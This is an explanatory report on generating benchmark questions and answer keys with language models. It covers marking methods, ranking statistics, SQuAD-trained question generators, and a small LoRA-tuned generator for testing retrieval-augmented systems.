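# Using fine-tuned language models to write benchmark questions and answers: quality control and circular evaluation

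## Test items, answer keys and the roles a model can play

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure and compare what language models can do. People wrote most of the early ones by hand, but a language model can also write questions about facts it picks out of a text, and can repeat this for any number of texts. Teams in fields including metallurgy and nuclear engineering published tests of this kind in 2026. Whether such a test measures anything depends on the quality of its questions and stored answers, and on whether the model that wrote it has an unfair advantage when it is tested on it.

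### One complete item

*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. It starts from a passage, the source text, which contains the words "in 1903, boston participated in the first modern world series". The question is "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the stored answer is "1903". The stored answer is the answer key, against which a person or a program marks each response.

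This is a factoid question, one whose answer is a single short fact such as a name, a date or a number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give "Where is the Louvre Museum located?" as another. Factoid questions suit automatic testing because short answers are easy to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test of 4,326 such questions, acknowledges that a model that does well on short facts may or may not be accurate over a long answer.

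Many questions about a passage are not factoid questions. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*, one of the best-known reading tests. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the passage. Dates and other numbers made up 19.8% of the answers they analysed, and proper names made up 32.6%. Most of the rest were phrases such as "property damage".

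The World Series item can be used in two different tests. In an open-book test, the examinee (the model or system under test) has the passage and must find the date in it. In a closed-book test, it gets only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, took the term "closed-book" from school exams. Scores on the two tests can differ greatly. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, gave SQuAD questions to a small model with 2.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. It got 16.7% right closed-book and 72.1% with the original passage, even though the answer to every question was somewhere in its training data.

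Some items only work open-book. For example, Alberti and colleagues' system generated the question "what person replaced the painting?", with the key "carlo saraceni". That may be a fair question for someone who has the passage, but nobody else can tell which painting it refers to.

### Why people generate tests

The most obvious reason to have a model write questions is cost. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $9 an hour and asked for up to five questions per paragraph in four minutes, which comes to 12 cents a question if the writer produces all five. Almost anyone can write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, but questions about reactor physics need specialists. NuclearQA, an earlier nuclear engineering test written by experts, has only 100 items. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) reached 1,239 in *NuclearQAv2* by combining questions from experts and textbook exercises with items that Llama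 3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote from the chapters of the same textbook. People still screened the model's output.

Old tests also become saturated, meaning that so many models score above 90% that the test no longer separates the best of them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that was the dominant general test through 2023.

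Leakage is a separate problem. When test questions get into a model's training data, a good score may reflect memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several routes, from web scrapers that pick up the test files to blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even tests with restricted access can leak indirectly, for instance when developers train one model on the outputs of another.

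A newly generated test avoids the problem of leaked questions, but the facts it asks about, such as the date of the first World Series, are still widely available on the web. That is fine for a closed-book test, which is meant to measure recall of such facts, but it is a problem when testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the approach its name. A RAG system indexes a collection of documents, searches it for text relevant to a user's question, and has a language model write an answer from the results.

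The builder of a RAG system needs test questions to compare settings, such as how to split the documents and how to search them. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, reviewed 63 papers on the subject and concluded that public question sets are usually a poor fit. These sets rely on public knowledge that the language model has already learned, so the model may answer correctly without using the search results. A hospital that wants to test whether its system finds information in its own records needs questions about those records. No public test has them, and having specialists write them is expensive.

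### Generator, filter, examinee, judge

Yuchi and colleagues generated their questions by prompting Llama with a portion of the textbook and written instructions on what makes a good question. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task, adjusting its parameters until its outputs resemble the examples. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with T5, a Google model initially trained largely to fill gaps in text, including a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. After they fine-tuned it on pairs of questions and answers, it could answer "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" with the date. A model can also be trained to write questions by fine-tuning it on passages, answers and matching questions.

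The generator is the model that writes the questions, the answer key or both. A filter discards bad items; it can be a person, a simple script or another model. The examinee is the model being tested. A judge grades answers that a script cannot mark reliably, and some teams also use a judge to rate the items.

One model can take several of these roles. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of industrial knowledge from 12,151 pieces of text. They used Qwen-Plus, accessed through Alibaba's cloud service, to write four questions on each piece. Scripts removed 3,100 of the 48,604 items, and human reviewers removed another 2,222. The reviewers' rejections included 745 items that could be answered only with the source document, which made them useless for a closed-book test. Qwen-Plus then took the test it had written and was also the main judge of the free-text answers.

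| Role | Wang and colleagues | Yuchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen-Plus | Llama 3 70B for some items; experts and textbook exercises for the rest |
| Filter | Scripts, then people | Rules in the prompt, then people |
| Examinee | 18 models, Qwen-Plus among them | Nine models, Llama 3 70B among them |
| Judge | Qwen-Plus, with two other models as a check | A separate language model, for short text answers |

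Overlaps like these can, but need not, lead to circular evaluation, in which the model being tested or a related model shapes the questions, answer key or filter in its own favour. Wang and colleagues, for example, checked whether Qwen models had an advantage on Qwen's questions and detected none.

### Marking the answers

Exact match, the strictest way to mark a factoid answer, gives a response 1 if it is identical to the key and 0 otherwise. Programs usually tidy both strings before comparing them. The procedure in *BOS Summary* (2026) converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. "The 1903." therefore matches the key "1903", but "In 1903" does not, because the procedure doesn't remove "in".

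Token F1 gives a response partial credit for words it shares with the key. Precision P is the share of the response's words that occur in the key, recall R is the share of the key's words that occur in the response, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the key is "1903" and the response is "in 1903", one of the response's two words is in the key, so P = 1/2. The response contains the key's only word, so R = 1, and F1 = (2 × 1/2 × 1)/(3/2), or about 0.67.

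Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness. If the key is "1903" and an examinee writes "Boston first played in the World Series in 1903", the answer is right but its F1 is only 0.22, because just one of the eight words left after normalization matches the key. If the key were "October 1903", the wrong answer "October 1904" would score 0.5.

Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong. In 20 cases the model had only phrased the right answer differently, and in another 20 it had given a valid answer that was missing from the key. A further 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. The remaining 93 answers (62%) were really wrong.

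A program that grades numerical answers can allow a margin of error. Yuchi and colleagues accept any figure within 15% of the key, which suits an estimate of uranium feed in kilograms. The same margin would be far too wide for the World Series item, because any year from 1618 to 2188 would pass.

For everything else, the common remedy is a model as judge, which sees the question, the key and the response and decides whether the response agrees with the key. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods with human marking on 1,288 answers from eight models. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, where 1 is perfect agreement. The eight models reasoned at length before answering, and string matching does worst on wordy answers, so the gap would probably be smaller for terse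 ones.

### Comparing two tests

Those correlations are Pearson correlations, and the same statistic can show how well a generated test agrees with a human-written one. For each system, take its distance from the average score on the first test and its distance from the average on the second, and multiply the two. Add up these products over all systems, then divide by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

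r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Suppose systems A, B, C and D score 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a human-written test and 90, 80, 60 and 70 on a generated one. Then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is r = 400/500 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs. Here the tests agree on five and disagree on C and D, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

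A change in scores can affect r without affecting tau. If D had scored 61 instead of 70 on the generated test, it would nearly tie with C, and r would rise to 0.94. Tau would stay at 0.67 because the two systems would still be in the wrong order. Tau is also a coarse measure with only four systems, since a random ordering reaches 0.67 or higher one time in six.

Adding ten points to every score on one test changes neither statistic, so neither detects a difference in level. In Wang and colleagues' study, the judge Qwen-Plus scored free-text answers 0.14 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the judge GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. Yet the two judges' rankings of the 18 examinees had a tau of 0.843, meaning they ordered 12 of 153 pairs differently. A lenient judge does little harm to a ranking but matters a great deal when there is a pass mark.

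### Training data and test data

Much of the early work on question generation aimed to produce training data, where errors are easier to tolerate. Alberti and colleagues generated millions of items for that purpose. When they inspected 46 that had passed their automatic check, only 39% were correct. Training on such items still raised their model's exact match on SQuAD2, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, from 78.7% to 81.2%. Errors that point in different directions can average out over millions of examples, and the team finished by fine-tuning on human-written questions, which could correct some of what the model had learned from the errors.

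The same items would be close to useless as a test. If the key to the World Series question were "1912", an examinee that correctly answered 1903 would lose the mark, and one that shared the generator's mistake would gain it. Adding more items of the same quality would not help. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, an examinee that answers every question correctly scores about 90%, whether the test has a thousand questions or a million.

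Human-written tests have this trouble too, so the fair comparison for a generated test is with real ones, faults included. Ho and colleagues sampled 200 items from four established reading tests and had to drop 39 because the key was wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA, which had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities along with a number of faulty keys. At one step they kept the same 1,073 questions and only replaced single numbers in the keys with acceptable ranges. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 56.5 to 58.4. (Their score is also called F1, but it combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the model attempted, and has nothing to do with shared words.)

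Rajpurkar and colleagues had allowed for the difference when they built SQuAD. They split the articles into 80% for training, 10% for development (checking a system while it is still being built) and 10% for the final test. They paid other crowdworkers to supply at least two more answers to each development and test question. Each training question had only its original answer.

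## Fine-tuning models to extract answers and write questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD for question-answering systems, but its records can also train a model to write questions, with the passage and answer as input and the question as output. Most of the generators that researchers fine-tuned between 2019 and 2023 worked in two steps. The first, answer extraction, selected a span of the passage that could serve as an answer. The second, question generation, produced a question which that span would answer.

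### What a training example contains

*Generative Language Models for Paragraph-Level Question Generation* (Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados, 2022) converts SQuAD and several similar datasets into a common format. Each example has a passage, one of its sentences, an answer that occurs in that sentence, and the question a person wrote for it. The converted version of SQuAD has 75,722 training examples.

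*Dataset Card for "lmqg/qg_squad"*, on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, gives an example. The passage defines heresy as a belief "strongly at variance with established beliefs or customs". The answer is "established beliefs or customs", and the question is "What is heresy mainly at odds with?"

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted questions worded differently from the passage, so they disabled copying and pasting and reminded the crowdworkers at every paragraph to avoid its phrases. They also told the crowdworkers to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers therefore trains a model to paraphrase and to choose short answers, although the data contains neither instruction.

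The model also learns from SQuAD's faults. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of the questions by hand, they found that 6.1% had either no unique answer or an answer they disagreed with. One crowdworker had asked for "the main goal of criminal punishment", where the passage mentioned only "a major goal". Because many of SQuAD's answers are not short facts, an extractor trained on it will often pick phrases like "established beliefs or customs", which someone building a factoid test has to throw out.

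### The two objectives

Write c for the passage (the context), s for the sentence, a for the answer and q for the question. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, define the two steps as:

ã = arg max P(a | c, s), over all possible answers a

q̃ = arg max P(q | c, s, a), over all possible questions q

P(a | c, s) is the probability that the extraction model assigns to answer a, given the passage c and the sentence s to look in. "Arg max" means the candidate with the highest probability, and the tilde marks model output. The second line selects a question the same way, with the answer added to the input.

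A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole question is a product:

P(q | c, s, a) = P(q₁ | c, s, a) × P(q₂ | q₁, c, s, a) × P(q₃ | q₁, q₂, c, s, a) × …

Suppose, for the World Series item, the model gives "when" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "did" a probability of 0.8 as the second. The opening "when did" then has a probability of 0.4. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the logarithm of the product of the word probabilities for the whole question, summed over all examples. Only the crowdworker's question counts as right, even if a different one would have been just as good.

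Finding the true arg max would mean checking every possible question, so programs approximate it. Alberti and colleagues' generator picked the most probable next token at each step. Ushio and colleagues (2022) used beam search, which extends several partial questions at once (four in their study) and returns the highest-scoring one.

People chose all the answers used to train the question model, but the extraction model supplies the answers for new items, so a badly extracted answer usually leads to a bad question.

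### Marking the sentence and the answer

The models also need to know which sentence, or which answer, they are supposed to work on. Ushio and colleagues put a special marker token on both sides of it. With # standing for that token, the World Series passage goes through the two steps like this:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | … # in 1903, boston participated in the first modern world series … # … | 1903 |
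| Question generation | … in # 1903 #, boston participated in the first modern world series … | when did the red sox first go to the world series |

(The passage and outputs come from Alberti and colleagues, who marked the answer in another way.)

The extraction model could instead have returned "boston" or "the pittsburgh pirates", the opponents named later in the sentence. The question would then have had to ask who played in that series, not when, so the first step decides which fact the question tests. The second step can replace words from the passage. The passage as Alberti and colleagues print it has "boston", but the generator wrote "the red sox", which is clearer to someone who has never seen the passage. A generator that can replace names this way can also put in a wrong one.

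A program repeats both steps for each sentence. If it takes one answer per sentence, a passage of eight sentences gives at most eight items.

Marking the answer in the passage shows which occurrence the question should be about. Pasting the answer in after the passage can leave this ambiguous because, as *Question Answering and Question Generation for Finnish* (2022) points out, the answer can occur more than once. For example, a passage on Boston could mention 1903 in connection with both the World Series and the opening of a museum.

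*Automated question generation and question answering from Turkish texts* (Akyon, Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a multilingual version of T5 and compared its questions with human-written ones by BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of the generated words that also occur in the human question. The model scored 43.6 with text prefixes, 45.2 with markers and 46.1 with both, so the measured benefit is modest. Working sentence by sentence also has a practical weakness, because the program has to find the sentences first. Turkish abbreviations such as "Ar. Gör." contain full stops that don't end a sentence, and the team had to write special rules for them.

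Giving the model the answer matters more than how the answer is marked. In 2022, Ushio and colleagues paid people to rate questions on 500 SQuAD passages, with five raters per question and a three-point scale. One criterion was whether the intended answer actually answered the question. On this criterion, T5-large averaged 2.80 when it had the whole passage with the answer marked, 2.46 when only the sentence was marked, and 2.47 when the answer was marked but the rest of the passage was missing.

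The 2.46 rating is a little unfair, because a model that isn't given the intended answer can write a good question about something else in the sentence and still be rated low. The 2.47 is more informative, because that model had the answer but not the surrounding text, which a question writer needs to work out, for instance, who "he" is.

### Scoring a span when there is no question

The extraction model that Ushio and colleagues used writes its answer out as text. Alberti and colleagues used one that gives a score f to every span of up to 32 tokens in the passage, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

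P(a | c) = exp f(a, c) / Σ exp f(a′, c)

The sum runs over all allowed spans a′. The formula has no s because this model chooses from the whole passage. A small network computes the scores from the output of BERT, a Google model that turns each token into a list of numbers describing it in context.

Question-answering systems commonly score the start and end of a span separately and add the two scores, f = g(start) + h(end). Alberti and colleagues did this for their question-answering model. It works there because the question usually has only one good answer, so the best start and the best end belong to the same span.

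Without a question, a passage has several good answers, and a model that scores starts and ends separately can join the start of one answer to the end of another. Suppose "1903" and "the pittsburgh pirates" are equally good answers. Then "1903" and "the" score equally high as starts, and "1903" and "pirates" score equally high as ends, which gives four combinations with the same total. Two are the intended answers. One is impossible because it starts at "the" and ends at the earlier "1903". The last runs from "1903" to "pirates", taking in most of the sentence, and is as probable as either good answer. If all other spans have negligible probability, a third of the sampled answers will be useless.

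Alberti and colleagues avoided this by feeding the numbers for the start and the end into the extra network together, so that the value of an end could depend on where the span began. They called this critical but published no comparison with separate scoring. Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*. They generated questions from answers chosen in different ways, trained a question-answering model on each set, and tested it on SQuAD's development questions. Joint scoring led to 79.1% exact match and separate scoring to 77.2%. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training data, because separate scoring kept proposing the same answers and produced only 83,534 questions, compared with 229,297 for joint scoring.

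They also tried using every name, date and number that a standard tagging program found, which led to only 59.3%. The tagger did badly because about half of SQuAD's answers are other kinds of phrase. A factoid test doesn't need those, so the low result matters less there.

For the second step, Alberti and colleagues used BERT. It was originally trained to fill gaps, so they fine-tuned it to predict the question from left to right. They labelled each token 0 for the question, 1 for the passage or 2 for the answer, with label 2 replacing the markers. For each stretch of text, the program drew one answer at random from the ten with the highest scores rather than taking the arg max. This spread the questions over more facts. A round-trip check then discarded items for which a third model's answer differed from the key.

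### Larger generators

Puri and colleagues used the same method with larger models. To see what each step contributed, they trained the generator on half of SQuAD's training articles and had it write questions about the other half. They first kept the human answers and replaced only the questions. A question-answering model trained on questions from a generator with 117 million parameters reached 76.6% exact match. With a generator of 8.3 billion parameters, it reached 84.9%, close to the 86.3% for human questions.

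Extracting answers was harder than writing questions. With a 1.2-billion-parameter question generator and no filtering, the result was 83.7% with human-chosen answers and 79.2% with the best extracted answers, even though the extracted answers yielded five times as many questions. Making the extractor more than three times as large raised the result by only 0.1 points. Puri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task itself, since one passage has many acceptable answers and the model must produce several of them.

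In their largest run, the models wrote 19.9 million questions about Wikipedia, about 227 times as many as the 87,599 in SQuAD's own training set. Training on the generated questions raised the score by less than a point, from the 87.7% achieved with SQuAD's questions to 88.4%.

One of their examples shows that such items can fall well short of test quality. The passage says Albert Einstein had reservations about the interpretation of quantum mechanics and contributed indirectly to quantum field theory. The table gives one answer and several questions meant for it. The human question asks which theory Einstein had reservations about, while the largest model's question ends "what theory did he indirectly contribute to?" These questions have different answers, so at least one of them does not match the answer in the table. The largest model's question also never names Einstein, so it would be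 useless in a closed-book test.

### Two models, one model or a single pass

By 2023, researchers had arranged the two steps in different ways, but they had used different data and measures, so nobody could tell which arrangement was best. Ushio and colleagues compared three of these arrangements.

In the pipeline design, one model extracts answers and a separate model writes questions. In the multitask design, a single model is trained on examples of both tasks, and each input starts with "extract answer" or "generate question" to indicate the task. In the end-to-end design, the model reads the passage once and writes all the question-answer pairs as a single string, in the form "question: …, answer: …", with a vertical bar between pairs. It is trained to maximize P(y | c), the probability of that string given the passage.

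Ushio and colleagues trained T5 and BART on SQuAD for each design. BART is a Facebook model pretrained to repair damaged text. The trained generators then wrote questions and answers for passages from Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, the New York Times and Reddit. For each domain, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small question-answering model, on the generated pairs and tested it on human-written questions from the same domain. For comparison, they also trained it on human-written pairs.

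| Source of the training pairs | Average F1 | Average exact match | Training pairs per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.3 | 37.3 | 3,141 |
| T5-large, pipeline | 52.0 | 33.9 | 12,239 |
| T5-large, multitask | 49.5 | 30.9 | 12,148 |
| T5-large, end-to-end | 53.7 | 37.3 | 6,555 |
| BART-large, pipeline | 51.7 | 34.0 | 11,900 |
| BART-large, multitask | 54.3 | 36.7 | 11,752 |
| BART-large, end-to-end | 17.5 | 10.2 | 2,012 |

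Two of the generators beat the human data on F1, T5-large end-to-end by 0.4 points and BART-large multitask by 1.0. On exact match, one tied with the human data and the other scored lower. These scores are averages, and the results differed widely between domains. BART-large multitask was 7.7 F1 points ahead of the human data on Amazon reviews and 3.7 behind on the New York Times.

The best design depends on the model. BART-large failed almost completely at end-to-end generation, producing few question-answer pairs, and those were poor. Ushio and colleagues suggest that T5 had an advantage because its original training, unlike BART's, included tasks with structured text.

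Both winning generators had also supplied far more pairs than people had, so Ushio and colleagues randomly cut four of the generated sets to the size of the human set, repeating this ten times. None of the four then beat the human data. BART-large multitask fell below T5-large end-to-end, so its lead in the table came from volume. The human questions also did better when T5-large wrote questions for the same human-chosen answers, which kept the number of pairs equal. F1 was 53.3 with the human questions and 48.9 with the generated ones.

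The two-step designs take a lot of compute because they process every sentence separately and generate text twice for each. Ushio and colleagues put the compute for T5-large at 9.2 times that of the end-to-end design, and the pipeline also needs twice the memory. They report that it produces 2.7 times as many pairs, although the counts in the table above give only about 1.9 times. By either figure, each pair takes at least three times as much compute.

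The end-to-end design also reverses the usual order by putting each question before its answer. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) had tested the effect of order in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*. They trained BART on SQuAD to write either the answer or the question first, then used the generated pairs to train a question-answering model for four other datasets. Putting the question first worked better on all four. On a set of real Google searches, for example, exact match was 49.8% with the question first and 47.8% with the answer first. It rose to 52.6% when the model wrote the question, reread the passage with the question attached, and then gave the answer.

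Their explanation is that an answer chosen before the question is written may be cut short or include stray words. A model that writes its answers freely can instead produce answers that do not occur in the passage, and Shakeri and colleagues had to discard 10 to 15% of their pairs for this reason. Choosing the answer first is still useful because a test builder can decide in advance to ask only about dates, for example, or only about people.

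### Good training data, unknown test quality

All of these comparisons measure how well a model does after training on the generated pairs, and none used the generated questions as the test. A model can score well even when many of the answer keys it trained on are wrong, as Alberti and colleagues' results showed. Ushio and colleagues did not have people check their 2023 pairs, though they say a check would have strengthened the work. They also used only one question-answering model, so even their ranking of the designs as sources of training data might change with another model.

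In *A Feasibility Study of Answer-Agnostic Question Generation for Education*, Dugan, Miltsakaki and colleagues (2022) took an existing T5 model fine-tuned on SQuAD for answer extraction, question generation and question answering, and ran it on three chapters of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*. Three research assistants rated 100 of the resulting question-answer pairs. By majority vote, they would have used only 33% as flashcards. They judged that only 56% made sense without the text and 61% were relevant to the chapter.

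Over all 300 question-answer pairs in the study, each assistant judged about 90% of the answers correct. The problems were in what the questions covered and how much they left out. SQuAD has no examples of a crowdworker skipping a sentence because nothing in it was worth asking about, and the program took an answer from nearly every sentence it could.

When Dugan and colleagues ran the same model on human-written summaries of the chapters, 83% of the questions were acceptable and 94% made sense on their own. A summary leaves out minor points and tends to name things in full, so much of the selection happens before the model starts. The 83% may be somewhat too high, because the assistants who rated the questions had also written the summaries. They also differed in strictness, with one accepting 70% of the pairs over the whole study and another 48%.

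### The training questions set the style

Alberti and colleagues trained one set of models on SQuAD2 and another on Natural Questions, and ran both on the same passages. Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, had collected real queries typed into Google and had annotators look for the answers on Wikipedia pages. The two sets of models wrote noticeably different questions:

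| Passage about | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on SQuAD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | what was the population of chicago in 1857? (over 90,000) | what was the weight of the brigg's hotel? (22,000 tons) |
| A painting | where is the death of the virgin located? (louvre) | what person replaced the painting? (carlo saraceni) |
| A television series | when did rick and morty get released? (2012) | what executive suggested that rick be a grandfather? (nick weidenfeld) |

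The difference comes from how people wrote the training questions. Someone typing a query into Google has not seen the page that will answer it, so the query has to name its subject. SQuAD's crowdworkers had the paragraph in front of them and could write "the painting" without saying which one. They also had to write several questions about each paragraph, which pushes a writer towards small details.

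The search style is the obvious choice for a closed-book test. An open-book test can use either style, but SQuAD-style questions have the advantage of covering details that an examinee is less likely to know already. Neither style guarantees a correct key. For example, an examinee that knew *Rick and Morty* first aired in December 2013 would lose the mark if the key gave a different date.

A question generator tends to keep the style of its training questions even when it is given different kinds of passages. Shakeri and colleagues ran their generator on medical abstracts, news stories and film plots, and reported that the types of question were still limited to those in SQuAD. In 2022, Ushio and colleagues tried a harder case, subjective questions about reviews, such as "how is the hero?" A generator trained only on SQuAD did very poorly on these. The best results came from training on SQuAD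 first and then on examples from the new domain, with only 637 to 875 examples per category. A team that wants questions in its own style may therefore make some progress with several hundred good examples.

### What has changed since

The experiments of 2019 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest and covered a narrow kind of question. The generators that Ushio and colleagues compared in 2023 had at most 770 million parameters and could read about 500 tokens at a time, so they had to process longer documents in pieces. Their answers were a few words long, and each question took one step of reasoning. They could generate "Who directed this film?" but not "Where was the director of this film born?" if the two facts appeared in different places.

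They were also English only. The 2022 study had included seven other languages, but the results were uneven. The best English model scored 27.2 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, while the best German model scored 0.9. The German training set was about an eighth the size of the English one.

Researchers still fine-tune models to write questions. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 outscored much larger prompted models at this task, though the questions were meant for extracting facts from documents, not for tests.

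Some systems that prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it also choose the fact before writing the question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) gives the instructions for one that writes questions from news articles. The model must extract one fact, briefly explain any name the reader may not know, and replace expressions like "last Tuesday" with an actual date. Later it picks a keyword that carries specific information. These instructions state requirements that a fine-tuned extractor could only infer from thousands of examples, or could not learn at all if it were trained on SQuAD.

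Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Their program first tags the names, dates and places on a page, much as Puri and colleagues' weakest extractor did. It then selects up to three as possible answers, each of which must be hard to guess, stay the same over time, and be the only correct way to complete the text before it. The model writes a question only after the answers are selected.

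Calderon and colleagues also wrote reversed questions, in which the other half of the fact is the answer. If the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, one question asks where the band first played and the other asks which band first played there. The 13 models they tested did worse on the reversed questions, even though they were just as good at recognizing the right answer in a list of choices. The same fact can therefore make an easier or a harder question, depending on which part the generator picks as the answer.

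## Small fine-tuned generators compared with large prompted models

Prompting a large model requires no training examples or training run, but making many calls to one can be costly. In *Know Your RAG*, Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues (2024) at IBM wanted to let developers generate varied questions for testing RAG systems without that cost. They first generated questions by prompting Llama 3 70B, which Yuchi and colleagues also used, and then trained a much smaller model to do the same job.

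### Four types of question

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues classify a question by how its passage answers it:

| Type | What the passage provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | One piece of information, which can't be partly right | "What supply voltage should I use?", with a table of a sensor's electrical properties |
| Summary | An answer in several parts, so a shorter answer can be partly right | "Summarize their key findings for me", with the conclusion of a paper |
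| Reasoning | No stated answer, but enough to infer one | Whether a company's electricity use rose over five years, with a report on its usage |
| Unanswerable | Neither an answer nor the means to infer one | "Is tomato a fruit or a vegetable?", with a patent on a coffee machine |

Single-fact questions are roughly what this report calls factoid questions.

The types matter because the search settings that suit one may not suit another. The team combined two search methods, one that matches words and one that compares meanings, and measured how often the right passage appeared in the top five results. On questions about news stories, using the best setting for each type, this happened for 54.0% of single-fact questions and 37.9% of reasoning questions. Single-fact questions did best with a mix of the two methods, and reasoning questions with word matching alone. A developer who tested only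 single-fact questions would have picked the wrong setting for the others and expected too much of it. (The sample had only about 124 reasoning questions, so the second percentage is rough.)

When the team prompted Llama with a short set of instructions from a Hugging Face guide, 95% of the resulting questions asked for a single fact. The instructions begin with a request for "a factoid question", so this result mostly reflects the prompt rather than a limitation of the model.

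Llama also assigned the labels and was biased towards the single-fact label. For example, it gave that label to "What devices use a USB cable?" when the passage listed the devices in one sentence, even though an answer naming only some of them would be partly correct. As a check, four people labelled 600 questions from public datasets. Llama's agreement with their majority label was 9% to 16% lower than the individual annotators'.

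A result of 95% is good for building a factoid test but bad for testing a RAG system whose users often ask for procedures or comparisons.

### Writing statements first

To get the other types, the team had Llama write statements about the passage before it wrote any questions:

1. Llama describes the theme of the passage in a few words.
2. It extracts up to five factual statements, each of which must make sense on its own.
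3. For summary questions, it merges these into three broader statements. For reasoning questions, it draws three conclusions from them.
4. The program picks a statement at random, and Llama writes a question that only this statement answers.

For example, the statement "Paris is the capital of France" leads to the question "What is the capital of France?" The conclusion that Paris is a significant economic hub leads to "What is the role of Paris in the European Union?", which is too open-ended for a short answer key.

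When given the theme, Llama tended to write questions that named their subject, such as "What is the population of Paris?" Without the theme, its questions were more like "What's the city's population?", which is useless in a closed-book test because it doesn't name the city.

Like the older extractors, this method chooses the answer before writing the question, but the answer is a whole sentence. If the answer key is a sentence giving the population of Paris in January 2023, exact match will mark the response "2,102,650" wrong, even though the number is right. Someone using these items as a factoid test would have to shorten the keys or use a judge.

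### Training the small model

The small model was Flan-T5-large, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions. It has 785 million parameters. The team found that the two smaller versions could not pick out interesting information from the passages.

They fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

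W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million numbers. If B has 1,024 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 1,024 columns, together they have 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many. The number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, is called the rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but takes more memory to train. The IBM team trained 30% of the model's parameters, which is a lot for LoRA.

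The training data consisted of 36,000 question-answer pairs that Llama had written with the statement method, based on passages from six public datasets, including SQuAD2 and Natural Questions. The team did not use the human-written questions that came with the passages. Each training input began with a flag for the type of question, and the output was the question followed by the answer. The small model therefore learned to write a question from a passage without writing any statements.

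To test the generator on unfamiliar material, the team trained it six times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and had it write questions about passages from the omitted dataset. Generating 2,000 question-answer pairs took about 15 minutes on an Apple M1 Max, a laptop chip, or less than half a second per pair.

The small model could write all three answerable types of question but, as with Llama's statement method, did not always produce the type requested. It also wrote more unanswerable questions than Llama did. The team removed those and had Llama rate the rest from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the question made sense on its own, how specific it was, whether the passage answered it, and whether the passage supported the answer.

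On single-fact and reasoning questions, the small model's ratings were close to those of the statement method, but its answers had weaker support in the passage. Llama's answers were statements it had already taken from the text, whereas the small model had to write a question first and then compose an answer. The ratings make the small model look better than it is, because the team had already removed its unanswerable questions.

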